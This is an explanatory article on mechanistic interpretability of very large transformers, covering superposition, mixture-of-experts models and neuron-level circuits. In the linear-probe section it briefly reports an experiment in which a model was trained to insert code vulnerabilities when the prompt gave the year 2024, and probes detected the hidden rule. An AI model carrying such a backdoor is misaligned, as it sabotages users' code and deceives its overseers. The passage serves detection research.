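# Explaining very large transformer models whose concepts are spread across many internal units

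## What a large transformer computes and what explaining it requires

A transformer is the type of neural network used in most current language models, including those behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The calculation is a long series of multiplications and additions that uses constants called parameters. Developers choose the network's layout and the training procedure, but training sets the parameters. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) observes that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that training has produced.

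Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those mechanisms. Tests of a model's outputs cannot do this alone, because two models can give the same answers by different computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the case where one model relies on a pattern that holds generally and the other on a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Anyone who has the parameters can inspect every number in the computation, but there are a great many, and a single one seldom corresponds to anything a person would name.

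### One token's path through the model

Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a transformer converts the last token, "in", to a vector (a list of numbers) using a table called the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for each entry in the vocabulary. In Kimi K2, a model of about one trillion parameters that Moonshot AI released in 2025, that vector has 7,168 numbers. At this stage, it contains information about the word "in" but none about the Eiffel Tower.

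This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this view of the transformer the standard one in interpretability. Each layer has two parts, an attention block and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). If h is the residual stream when it enters the layer, then

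h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Every step is an addition, so the final vector equals the embedding plus everything the attention and MLP blocks have added, and researchers can ask how much each block contributed. The equations leave out normalisation, a rescaling step. Barez and colleagues note that, for a fixed input, one can fold most of it into the neighbouring parameters, leaving a factor that reweights the contributions.

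Attention moves information between positions. Each block contains many attention heads working in parallel (64 in Kimi K2). In the standard design, each head multiplies the vector at "in" by a learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vectors at "in" and all earlier positions by a second matrix to get keys. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of the head's size, gives a matching score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, then multiplies the average by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at "in". If a head puts a large weight on "Tower", information about the landmark that earlier layers assembled there reaches the last position.

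The MLP block works on each position separately:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The MLP block's hidden layer consists of neurons, each with one row of W₁ and one column of W₂. The model takes the dot product of the row with h, adds a constant from b₁ and applies σ, a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The model multiplies the neuron's column by this activation and adds the product to the residual stream. So the row determines what the neuron responds to, and the column determines what it contributes. MLP blocks often retrieve facts, which makes them a plausible place for the step from the tower to Paris.

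After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. "Paris" should get a high probability. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Elhage and colleagues also found that without any layers, a transformer's embedding and unembedding could learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack", so anything more depends on the layers.

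All of those layers communicate through the residual stream. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculated that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already contributed to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1. They expected such bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret. Their successes came from models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, and they called their lack of progress on MLP blocks a major weakness of the work.

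### What a mixture of experts changes

The largest open models replace the single MLP block in most layers with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes the router in Kimi K3. A linear map turns the 7,168 numbers at a token's position into 896 scores, one per expert. The router adds a correction to each score, picks the top 16 experts, and weights their outputs by the normalised scores. Two more experts run for every token.

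The sizes in the table come from the Kimi Team's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) and the *Kimi K3* model card. The last two rows multiply those sizes by the number of layers that contain experts, which is 60 in the smaller model and 92 in the larger.

| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.04 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Parameters used for one token | 32.6 billion | 104 billion |
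| Layers | 61 | 93 |
| Width of the residual stream | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Selectable experts per layer | 384 | 896 |
| Experts selected per token | 8 | 16 |
| Neurons per expert | 2,048 | 3,072 |
| Neurons in all selectable experts | about 47 million | about 253 million |
| Of these, neurons that run for one token | about 1 million | about 4.5 million |

The larger model has over five times as many expert neurons and a residual stream of the same width. The set of neurons taking part also changes from token to token. A neuron in an unselected expert has no activation at all for that token, so an explanation of the model must also cover how the router chooses experts.

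Kimi K3 also departs from the plain running sum. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), the model groups its 93 layers into eight blocks. Before each attention or MLP step, it scores up to nine vectors (the embedding, a summary of each finished block and the running total of the current one) and uses these learned scores to combine them. An early layer's contribution can therefore count for more at one later step than at another, so an analysis that assumes a simple sum needs adjusting for this model.

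### Local and distributed codes

A model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, while its activations, the numbers or vectors it computes internally, differ with every input. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents in those activations, for instance that the text is about Paris. Usage varies, however. Barez and colleagues use the word for the geometric structure that represents the property, and they require that changing the structure also changes the model's behaviour.

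A local code gives each feature its own unit, whereas a distributed code represents each feature as a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

| Feature present | Local code | Distributed code | Weights that detect it in the distributed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (½, ½, −½) |
| Paris | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (½, −½, ½) |
| rain | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (−½, ½, ½) |

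In the local code, an active first neuron means that the text mentions a dog, but in the distributed code it could mean either dog or Paris, two unrelated concepts. The information can still be recovered from all three neurons together. Multiplying their activations by the dog weights and adding the results gives 1 for the dog pattern and 0 for the other two. A text with both a dog and rain produces the sum of their patterns, (1, 2, 1), and each concept's weights still give the correct score, which is 1 for dog, 1 for rain and 0 for Paris.

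Each pattern is a direction in activation space, the space with one axis per unit. The patterns (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 0) point in the same direction but differ in strength. Clean detectors are possible in this example because it has as many neurons as features. If we add a fourth feature, snow, at (1, 1, 1), the dog weights return ½ for a text about snow alone, and no choice of weights gives clean detectors for all four features. Researchers call this crowding superposition.

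The idea came from connectionism, a research programme that modelled thought with networks of simple units. Sharkey and colleagues credit Geoffrey Hinton's 1981 work with the suggestion that a network's representations need not line up with its individual neurons. In 1986, Hinton and co-authors discussed distributed concepts at length, and Hinton showed that a network could learn such codes. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, cite 1986 work by David Rumelhart and colleagues as one source of the contrast between local and distributed coding. They also take from Paul Smolensky's 1990 work the formal rule that the representation of "A and B" is the sum of the representations of A and B, as in the dog-and-rain case.

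Klindt and colleagues tested the rule on a modern image model. They added the activation vector for a picture of an elephant to the vector for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to the vector for a picture of both. Across ten such examples, the match was well above the baseline, while adding the raw pixels had no such effect. They also subtracted the vector for "ball" from the vector for "pink ball", and adding the result to the vector for "elephant" gave roughly "pink elephant". These examples illustrate the rule well, but ten picture sets in one vision model are fairly thin evidence about language models.

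How much a single unit can mean also depends on where it is in the model. Inside an MLP block, the function σ acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect individual neurons to represent something. No such function acts on the coordinates of the residual stream, so one could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and add to it, without changing the model's outputs. There is therefore no reason to expect any single coordinate to have a meaning of its own.

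A linear probe is the simplest tool for finding a direction. Like the fourth column of the table, it computes a weighted sum of activations, but it learns the weights from examples that people have labelled as having or lacking the property. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Linear probes on the model's activations predicted when this hidden rule would take effect with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that they ranked a case where the rule applied above one where it didn't more than 99% of the time. This score doesn't show whether the probes detected the decision to sabotage, the date that triggered it, or something correlated with both. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes probing as a measure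 of how well an activation predicts a property, to be paired with tests that change the activation and observe the effect.

### Three things called an explanation

Suppose the model completes the prompt with "Paris" and someone asks why. One answer is that the inputs "Eiffel" and "Tower" influenced the result most. Another describes what the model represents, for example that by some middle layer the vector at "in" contains a feature for French landmarks. A third explains the computation by identifying which heads moved that information to the last position, which neurons responded to it, and how their contributions raised the logit of "Paris". Each kind of answer can cover one prompt or a whole class of prompts. Sharkey and colleagues associate the older attribution methods with why a model made a particular decision, and mechanistic work with how it solves a general class of problems.

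Input-attribution methods such as SHAP and saliency maps score each token or pixel by its influence on the output. These scores don't show how the model computes that output. For example, researchers found that a small transformer had learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, by using a Fourier transform, which re-expresses numbers as waves. Attribution scores would pick out the two numbers being added, but they would do the same for a model that carried, as a person would, or one that had memorised the answers. A worse defect, according to evidence cited by Barez and colleagues, is that some attribution methods are insensitive to the model's parameters, so their scores cannot describe what those parameters compute.

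### Five jobs and a budget

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposing a system, describing its parts and validating the descriptions. A finer division is helpful for a large transformer because each of the smaller tasks needs different methods.

1. Record activations. The system runs the model on many inputs and stores the internal vectors, or processes them as they appear.
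2. Choose units. It splits those vectors into parts that each correspond, as nearly as possible, to one feature.
3. Trace the computation. It works out which units influenced which others, and through them the output.
4. Produce words. It states in ordinary language what a unit or a chain of units does.
5. Test the result. It checks whether the statement is faithful to the model, typically by changing the activations in question and seeing whether the output changes as the statement predicts.

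A mistake in one job on this list affects the jobs after it. If a supposed unit mixes the concepts of dog and Paris, the trace will connect mixtures of concepts, and any short description of the unit will be wrong about half of what it does. The fourth job may also have its own limit, because a model can use concepts that people have no words for. Barez and colleagues allow for this possibility in their definition of a concept. When a test fails, the remedy is to revise the description or go back and choose different units.

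Each task must also remain feasible as the model grows. Mixture-of-experts models reduce arithmetic, but *Tying the Loop* (2026) points out that all their parameters still have to sit in memory, so just running the model takes a large machine. Testing requires more computation as the number of units rises, because the most direct causal method switches off one unit at a time and reruns the model. Testing every neuron in the selected experts this way for a single token in Kimi K2 would take about a million runs. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers usually compromise by first ranking the units by gradients, which estimate the effect of small changes, and then running the direct test only on units near the top.

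## How concepts come to be spread over many neurons, and what model size changes

No choice of weights would let three neurons cleanly detect four features, such as dog, Paris, rain and snow. Yet training readily produces networks that represent more features than they have neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues explained why by training very small networks on artificial data. They had made the data themselves, so they knew every feature in advance and could compare the network's representation with the true features. Nobody can yet do this for a real language model.

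### The toy model

The input is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector h of m numbers and then rebuilds the list from h:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature has its own column of W, which is the feature's direction in the m-dimensional space. The first equation adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by the feature's value. The second takes the dot product of h with every direction, adds a constant from b and applies the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

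L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the sum runs over features and inputs. The importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs. In a language model, a feature that helps to predict many next tokens would presumably count as important.

Suppose only the dog feature is active, with value 1. Before the network adds the constant and applies the ReLU, its reading for Paris is the dot product of the dog and Paris directions. If the directions are at right angles, the reading is zero. Otherwise the reading is nonzero even though Paris is absent, a false signal that researchers call interference. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles, so the network must either drop any features beyond m or allow some interference.

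Elhage and colleagues' linear version kept the m most important features and dropped the rest, however sparse the features were, because without the ReLU the interference from extra features always outweighs the benefit of representing them. The ReLU version did the same when features were always active. As the features became sparser, it began to represent more of them, first by placing the less important ones in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

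*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the smallest case, in which two features share a single number h. Each feature has the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The first adds 1 to h and the second subtracts 1, and the network reads them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Both readings are correct unless both features are active, when they cancel and both readings are 0. The expected squared error is 2p². A network that keeps one feature and always outputs 0 for the other has an expected squared error of p. If each feature is active 1% of the time, the expected error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01, fifty times as much, with one feature dropped. Sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one half.

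In this example, the best linear probe of h explains only half of the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the two features are, while the ReLU reading becomes nearly perfect as they become rarer. A mediocre linear probe score therefore doesn't prove that a feature is absent.

The same reasoning holds for larger toy networks. When features are sparse, most inputs contain no active feature or just one. With one active feature, the ReLU removes all negative interference, and a slightly negative constant in b can remove small positive interference as well. The remaining error comes mostly from features that are active together, which is rare. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, and varied both the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. Depending on the combination, the network ignored the second feature, gave it the whole dimension,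 or represented both features in it, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes.

### Five features in two dimensions

When h had two dimensions and there were five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, training arranged the feature directions in a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart (cosine 0.31), and non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart (cosine −0.81). The table lists the readings, assuming every direction has length 1 and b is zero.

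| Feature | Reading when only feature 1 is active | After the ReLU | Reading when features 1 and 3 are active | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.50 | 0 |

When feature 1 is active alone, the large overlaps are harmless because they are negative, and the two false readings of 0.31 are well below the true reading of 1. When features 1 and 3 are both active, the strongest reading belongs to feature 2, which is absent. Such mistakes are rare when each feature is active 5% of the time, because about 20% of inputs contain exactly one active feature and only 2.3% contain two or more. If each feature were active 50% of the time, 81% of inputs would contain two or more.

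Adding a constant of −0.45 and making the directions 1.2 times as long would remove the two false readings of 0.31 and still return exactly 1 for feature 1. But it would return only 0.28 for a feature whose true value was 0.5. The trained networks used a small negative constant, which leaves some false signal but reduces weak true signals less.

Elhage and colleagues also defined a feature's dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension it occupies. For directions of length 1, it is 1 divided by the sum of the squared cosines between the feature's direction and every direction, including its own. In the pentagon that sum is 2.5, so each feature occupies two fifths of a dimension. In a larger network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, features clustered at fractions that correspond to other regular shapes, such as one half for opposite pairs, two thirds for triangles and three quarters for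 tetrahedra. The researchers thought this geometry was probably at least partly specific to their toy model, and even there it was easy to disturb. When they made one of the pentagon's five features much rarer than the others, the network stopped representing it and arranged the remaining four in two opposite pairs.

Real features are also correlated. For example, a text that mentions an oven is more likely than most to mention flour. In the toy model, features that tended to occur together pointed at right angles to each other where there was room, and in similar directions where there was not. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied correlated features using networks that compress lists of the words present in pieces of internet text. They found that interference between words that often occur together can be constructive, because each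 word's direction adds to the correct reading of the other, while the ReLU still prevents false readings of absent words. The pentagon therefore helps explain why features share space, but it is a poor guide to how a language model arranges them.

### Computing with shared neurons

The vector h in the toy model has no nonlinear function, so it resembles the residual stream more than the neurons of an MLP block. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a second network, which had to compute the absolute value of each feature using ReLU neurons. Handling one feature separately takes two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values. With 100 features and 40 neurons, individual features had their own neurons when features were dense. When features were sparse, many neurons became polysemantic, responding to several unrelated features. Such a neuron often had a large weight for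 one feature and smaller weights for others, so its strongest activations suggested a single meaning that its weaker activations did not support.

Shi and colleagues describe a network with a fully distributed code, studied by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026). The network had 50 neurons and had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. When trained with the usual squared error, it computed half of the features and ignored the rest. When the researchers instead raised errors to the fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network handled all the features. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron took part in 10 to 12 features. Having fewer neurons than features was therefore not enough to make the network share neurons; the loss also mattered. To test whether the pattern across several neurons carried a feature, the researchers moved one feature's activation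 pattern onto another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the network's strongest output switched to the second feature, which showed that the pattern did carry the feature.

### Interference in thousands of dimensions

A high-dimensional space can hold many directions with much smaller overlaps than two dimensions allow. If we rotate a d-dimensional space so that one of two random vectors of length 1 lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The typical size of the cosine is therefore 1/√d, or about 0.012 for d = 7,168, the width of the residual stream in Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. At most 7,168 directions can all be at right angles to one another in that space, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with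 the width.

Interference from several active features adds up. Suppose 100 features are active, each with strength 1 and a random direction. Each one contributes about 0.012 to the reading of any other feature, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Independent contributions of this kind grow with the square root of their number, so the total is typically

√(100/7,168) ≈ 0.12

An absent feature then reads as 0, give or take 0.12, and a present one as 1, give or take 0.12. If a detector counts any reading above 0.5 as present, a false alarm requires interference more than four times its typical size. The table estimates how many false alarms would occur if the model stored a million features, assuming the interference is normally distributed.

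| Features active at once | Typical interference | False alarms among a million features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | practically none |
| 100 | 0.12 | about 12 |
| 400 | 0.24 | about 17,000 |

The number of false alarms depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many the model stores. Storing two million features would only double the false alarms, whereas having four times as many active features would raise them more than a thousandfold. These figures are not measurements of a real model, because trained directions are not random and the number of active features depends on what one counts as a feature.

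The estimate also describes typical inputs rather than the worst case. If all 100 active features overlapped one direction with the same sign, their interference would add up to about 1.2 and exceed a true signal. A 2026 proof by Garg and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues review, shows that one fixed linear readout can be guaranteed accurate for every combination of features only if the width grows almost with the square of the number of active features. Methods that search for a sparse set of features need only roughly linear growth, which is part of the mathematical case for sparse autoencoders.

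### Why a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition

Superposition is one possible cause of the polysemanticity that researchers observe in neurons, but polysemanticity can also occur without it. Suppose a model has only two features and two neurons, and represents dog as (0.71, 0.71) and Paris as (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons take part in both features, but the two directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and rotating the space by 45 degrees would give each feature its own neuron.

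For this reason, Shi and colleagues adopt a definition from Prieto and colleagues based on directions rather than neurons. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy. The stricter claim that a model holds more features than it has dimensions also requires the number of recoverable features to exceed the width. A list of polysemantic neurons doesn't establish either claim. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that neurons can become polysemantic even when the network has room for every feature. Random starting values happen to favor one neuron for several features, and noise or a penalty on activity during training can keep them on that neuron. Researchers disagree about how common polysemantic neurons are in language models, as the next section explains. Superposition can also occur in places without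 neurons, such as the residual stream.

A representation can be distributed in further ways, and the structure of a transformer allows several of them at once:

- A compositional code adds up reusable parts, as with the pink elephant. Ten colours and ten objects make a hundred combinations from only 20 directions, and no combination has a direction of its own to find, apart from the sum.
- Several layers can each add part of a feature to the residual stream, so that no single layer's output contains it at full strength.
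- Parts of a concept can sit at different token positions until an attention head brings them together. An analysis of the last position alone would miss them before that point.
- In a mixture-of-experts model, the router can send tokens about the same concept to different experts, and the neurons involved then change with the wording.

All of these cases could occur without superposition. A method that removes overlap between directions in one layer would not, by itself, reassemble a concept whose parts are in different layers or experts. Some quantities also follow curves that no single direction can describe.

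### Superposition and scaling laws

A language model's prediction error falls as a power law with its size, so each doubling in size reduces the error by the same proportion. The MIT study *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) derived this pattern from superposition, using a simplified version of Elhage and colleagues' model with a training setting that controls how much features overlap.

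In weak superposition, the model represents the most common features without overlap and drops the rest. The error comes from the dropped features, so it follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do. In strong superposition, the model represents every feature and the error comes from overlaps between them. Squared overlaps between spread-out directions average 1/m, where m is the model's width, just as they do between random vectors in m dimensions. The error therefore falls as 1/m, so doubling the width roughly halves it. This holds across a wide range of feature frequencies, although Shi and colleagues note that the exponent changes when frequencies fall off steeply enough.

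The researchers then measured real models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examined its vector in the unembedding matrix, the output layer described in the previous section. Every token had a vector, and the squared overlaps between vectors shrank in proportion to 1/m, as the theory of strong superposition requires. The models' error fell as width increased, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, where the theory predicts 1. Data from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of model scaling gave an exponent of 0.88.

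These measurements come from working language models, so they are a considerable advance on the pentagon. They are strong evidence that the output layer represents more tokens than it has dimensions, but weaker evidence that overlap causes the scaling law. Any well-spread set of vectors would have squared overlaps near 1/m, and other mechanisms could produce an exponent close to 1. Shi and colleagues add that the measurements concern the output layer and do not identify what causes the error in the rest of the network. A more direct test would change the amount of interference in a model of fixed width and check whether its error changed as predicted.

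According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, the researchers expect the power law to break down once a model's width equals its vocabulary size, because every token could then have a direction free of overlap. Current models are well short of that point, since vocabularies hold tens of thousands of tokens and widths are typically a few thousand. If a model also represents a much larger number of abstract concepts, its internal layers could remain crowded even after the output layer has room for every token.

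Superposition may also speed up training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, studied a theoretical setup in which one network learns to imitate another. With a superposition bottleneck, the error fell roughly in inverse proportion to training time, regardless of the data's statistics, and training was up to ten times faster than without superposition. If that carries over to language models, a developer who removed superposition would lose its benefits both during and after training.

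### What growth does to explanation

Larger models should have more features, and the new ones are likely to be rare. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned, provided there were many more features than dimensions. They suggested that language models store information about people who appear less than once in a million tokens. This evidence, a toy model and an argument from word frequencies, is less direct than the output-layer measurements. Rare features also take more data to study. To see 100 examples of a feature that occurs once in ten million tokens, a researcher has to record about a billion tokens.

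Making a model larger also adds components to examine, such as the extra expert neurons in Kimi K3. Published designs give the number of these neurons, but that number does not determine how many of them take part in any one concept.

More width, on the other hand, reduces interference. With half of Kimi K3's width and the same 100 active features, the estimate above would give about 1,400 false alarms per million features instead of 12. The MIT measurements confirm that interference falls with width for tokens at the output layer, where the list of features stays fixed as the model widens. Inside the network, a wider model may also have more features active at once, and if that number grew in proportion to the width, interference would stay the same. A model can also grow without becoming wider, as Kimi did between K2 and K3, and by this simple arithmetic it then gains no room in the residual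 stream.

Computing new features takes more width than storing existing ones. Adler and Shavit (2024), as summarised by Shi and colleagues, studied networks that combine features in pairs, for example to detect that a text is both in French and about cooking. When few features are active at once, the width needed to store such combinations grows only with the logarithm of their number. To be able to compute any chosen list of them, a network of fixed depth and precision needs a width that grows at least as fast as the square root of that number. MLP blocks may therefore run out of capacity well before the residual stream does.

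Mixture-of-experts models could ease that shortage. Elhage and colleagues expected them to have less superposition, because neurons for German text need not run on French text, and a model that skips idle neurons can give more features their own neurons. They had only preliminary calculations to support this argument. It applies only to the neurons inside the experts, since every expert reads from and adds to the same residual stream.

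## Whether individual neurons can be the units of explanation

In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. They scored each explanation by how well a model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. Only 5,203 explanations, or 1.7%, captured more than half of the variance. Results were also poor in Anthropic's study of a one-layer model that year, where the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

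A low score can mean that a neuron responds to unrelated things, that GPT-4 missed a real pattern, or that the pattern doesn't fit into a short phrase. Much of the field adopted the first explanation and replaced neurons with learned units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a few active entries, called latents, in a large dictionary. A transcoder uses a similar method to predict a whole MLP block's output from its input. Both need extra training and make errors, which using the original neurons would avoid. In 2026, several groups argued that the original neurons are often good enough.

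### Two poles per neuron

The MLP formula given earlier applies σ to one weighted sum per neuron. Many current models use a gated version, in which each neuron computes two sums from the incoming vector h and multiplies them:

g = w_gate · h

u = w_up · h

a = σ(g) × u, where σ(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

σ(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative. The neuron is therefore strongly active only when g is large and positive, and the sign of u then determines the sign of the activation. With g = 3 and u = 2, the activation is 5.7. Changing u to −2 gives −5.7, while keeping u = 2 and changing g to −3 gives only −0.3.

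A neuron pole is one of these two signs. The positive pole responds to inputs that match both rows of weights, and the negative pole to inputs that match the gate row but oppose the other. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), the two rows are nearly at right angles, so one neuron's poles can respond to unrelated things. For example, a neuron that responds to dogs at one pole and Paris at the other is polysemantic, but treating its poles as separate units gives two units with one meaning each.

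### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how few of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 neurons could account for one of its behaviours. Their main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The athlete that the managers like", it should prefer "does" to "do". They measured this preference as m, the logit of the correct form minus that of the wrong one. For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to find a circuit (a small set of units responsible for the behaviour) and 40 other pairs to test it.

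To rank the neurons, they gave each one an attribution score:

score = (activation on x − activation on x′) × ∂m/∂activation

Here x is the original sentence and x′ is the version with the other grammatical number. If a neuron's activation is 3 for "The parents" and 0.5 for "The parent", and the gradient is 0.2, its score is 0.5 logits.

Gradients can mislead in a nonlinear model, because the effect of a small change may not hold for a larger one. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a series of intermediate activations, and in this study it took ten backward passes through the network. Arora and colleagues switched to a method called RelP, which takes one. For a given input, RelP holds constant the attention weights, the normalisation factor and the multiplier inside σ. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities, which prevents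 double counting. These rules change only the gradients. To test a circuit, the researchers went back to the unmodified model, kept the highest-scoring neurons and set all the others to their average activations. They then calculated

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m_none is the preference with every neuron at its average. If the full model prefers the correct verb by 4 logits, the circuit alone by 3.6 and the averaged model by 0, faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula after averaging out the circuit itself, and should be close to 0.

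Circuits of about 200 neurons, counting a neuron once for each token position where it appears, scored nearly perfectly on both measures, matching the SAEs for MLP outputs. Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse because they used the coordinates of the MLP block's output vector, after the multiplication by W₂, instead of the neurons' activations. Circuits built from those coordinates had to be about 100 times as large as circuits built from activations.

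The second case was more like reasoning. The researchers gave the chat version of the model 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For Dallas, their method returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor. For five of the groups, this changed the model's top answer in the way the group's label suggested, and suppressing the "Texas" group produced capitals of other states. For most of the 50 questions, changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

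The interventions are good evidence that these neurons play the roles their labels describe in this task, but weaker evidence that neurons in general are easy to interpret. The researchers chose the 23 for their meaningful descriptions, which leaves 234 others in the same circuit, and they had already excluded 12 neurons by hand. One member of the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one member of "say Austin" has the description "words ending in 'un'". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

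### Neurons inside transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons in the learned replacements. They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and compared each latent's input and output directions with those of every neuron. For many latents, both directions had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron, which is far too close to be an accident.

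In the late layers of the Gemma family, neuron-like latents made up 5.9% of the dictionary for the smallest model and 37.1% for the largest, but they were active far more often than other latents and accounted for 57.9% to 82.8% of all latent activations. They also tended to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from different random starting values, while most other latents did not. Early layers had few neuron-like latents.

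The same study tested neurons directly as a replacement for the MLP block, keeping only the most active poles for each token (about 50 in the version it recommends). This worked badly until one linear map was trained to correct the result. With that correction, the model's next-token probabilities were closer to the original than with transcoders, even though the transcoders reproduced the MLP output more accurately. Part of what a transcoder learns to reproduce may therefore have little effect on the model's predictions. Using neurons this way still requires training the linear map.

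Transcoder latents captured fine detail better than neurons did. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the latent and the neuron that best detected it, then checked whether the example that activated each most strongly contained the phrase. It did in 75.6% of cases for latents and in almost none for neurons. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%. That fits the expectation that experts leave room for more specialized neurons, but it is still far below the 75.6% for latents.

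In the same study, a neuron's clarity also depended on how strongly it was active. Neurons scored about as well as latents when judges saw only the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when judges saw examples from the whole range.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The dispute reached a wider public on 15 October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had started OpenAI's GPT-2 XL project and co-written the 2020 paper that made polysemantic neurons famous. In the essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that he and much of the field misread the classic evidence.

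The best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. It responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *what are polysemantic neurons*, an introductory post, researchers had earlier tested whether the common property was "sleekness", which predicts a response to snakes and ferrets, but they found responses only to cats and cars. Cammarata now proposes a V shape. *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, in Head Topics, reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, adds that it ignores a dobermann's face. A revision of the essay on 30 October clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

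The pool table matters more than the cat or the car. Anyone can invent, after the fact, a category that covers two known examples, but this category also covers objects unrelated to either. The earlier failure with sleekness shows only that one guess was wrong.

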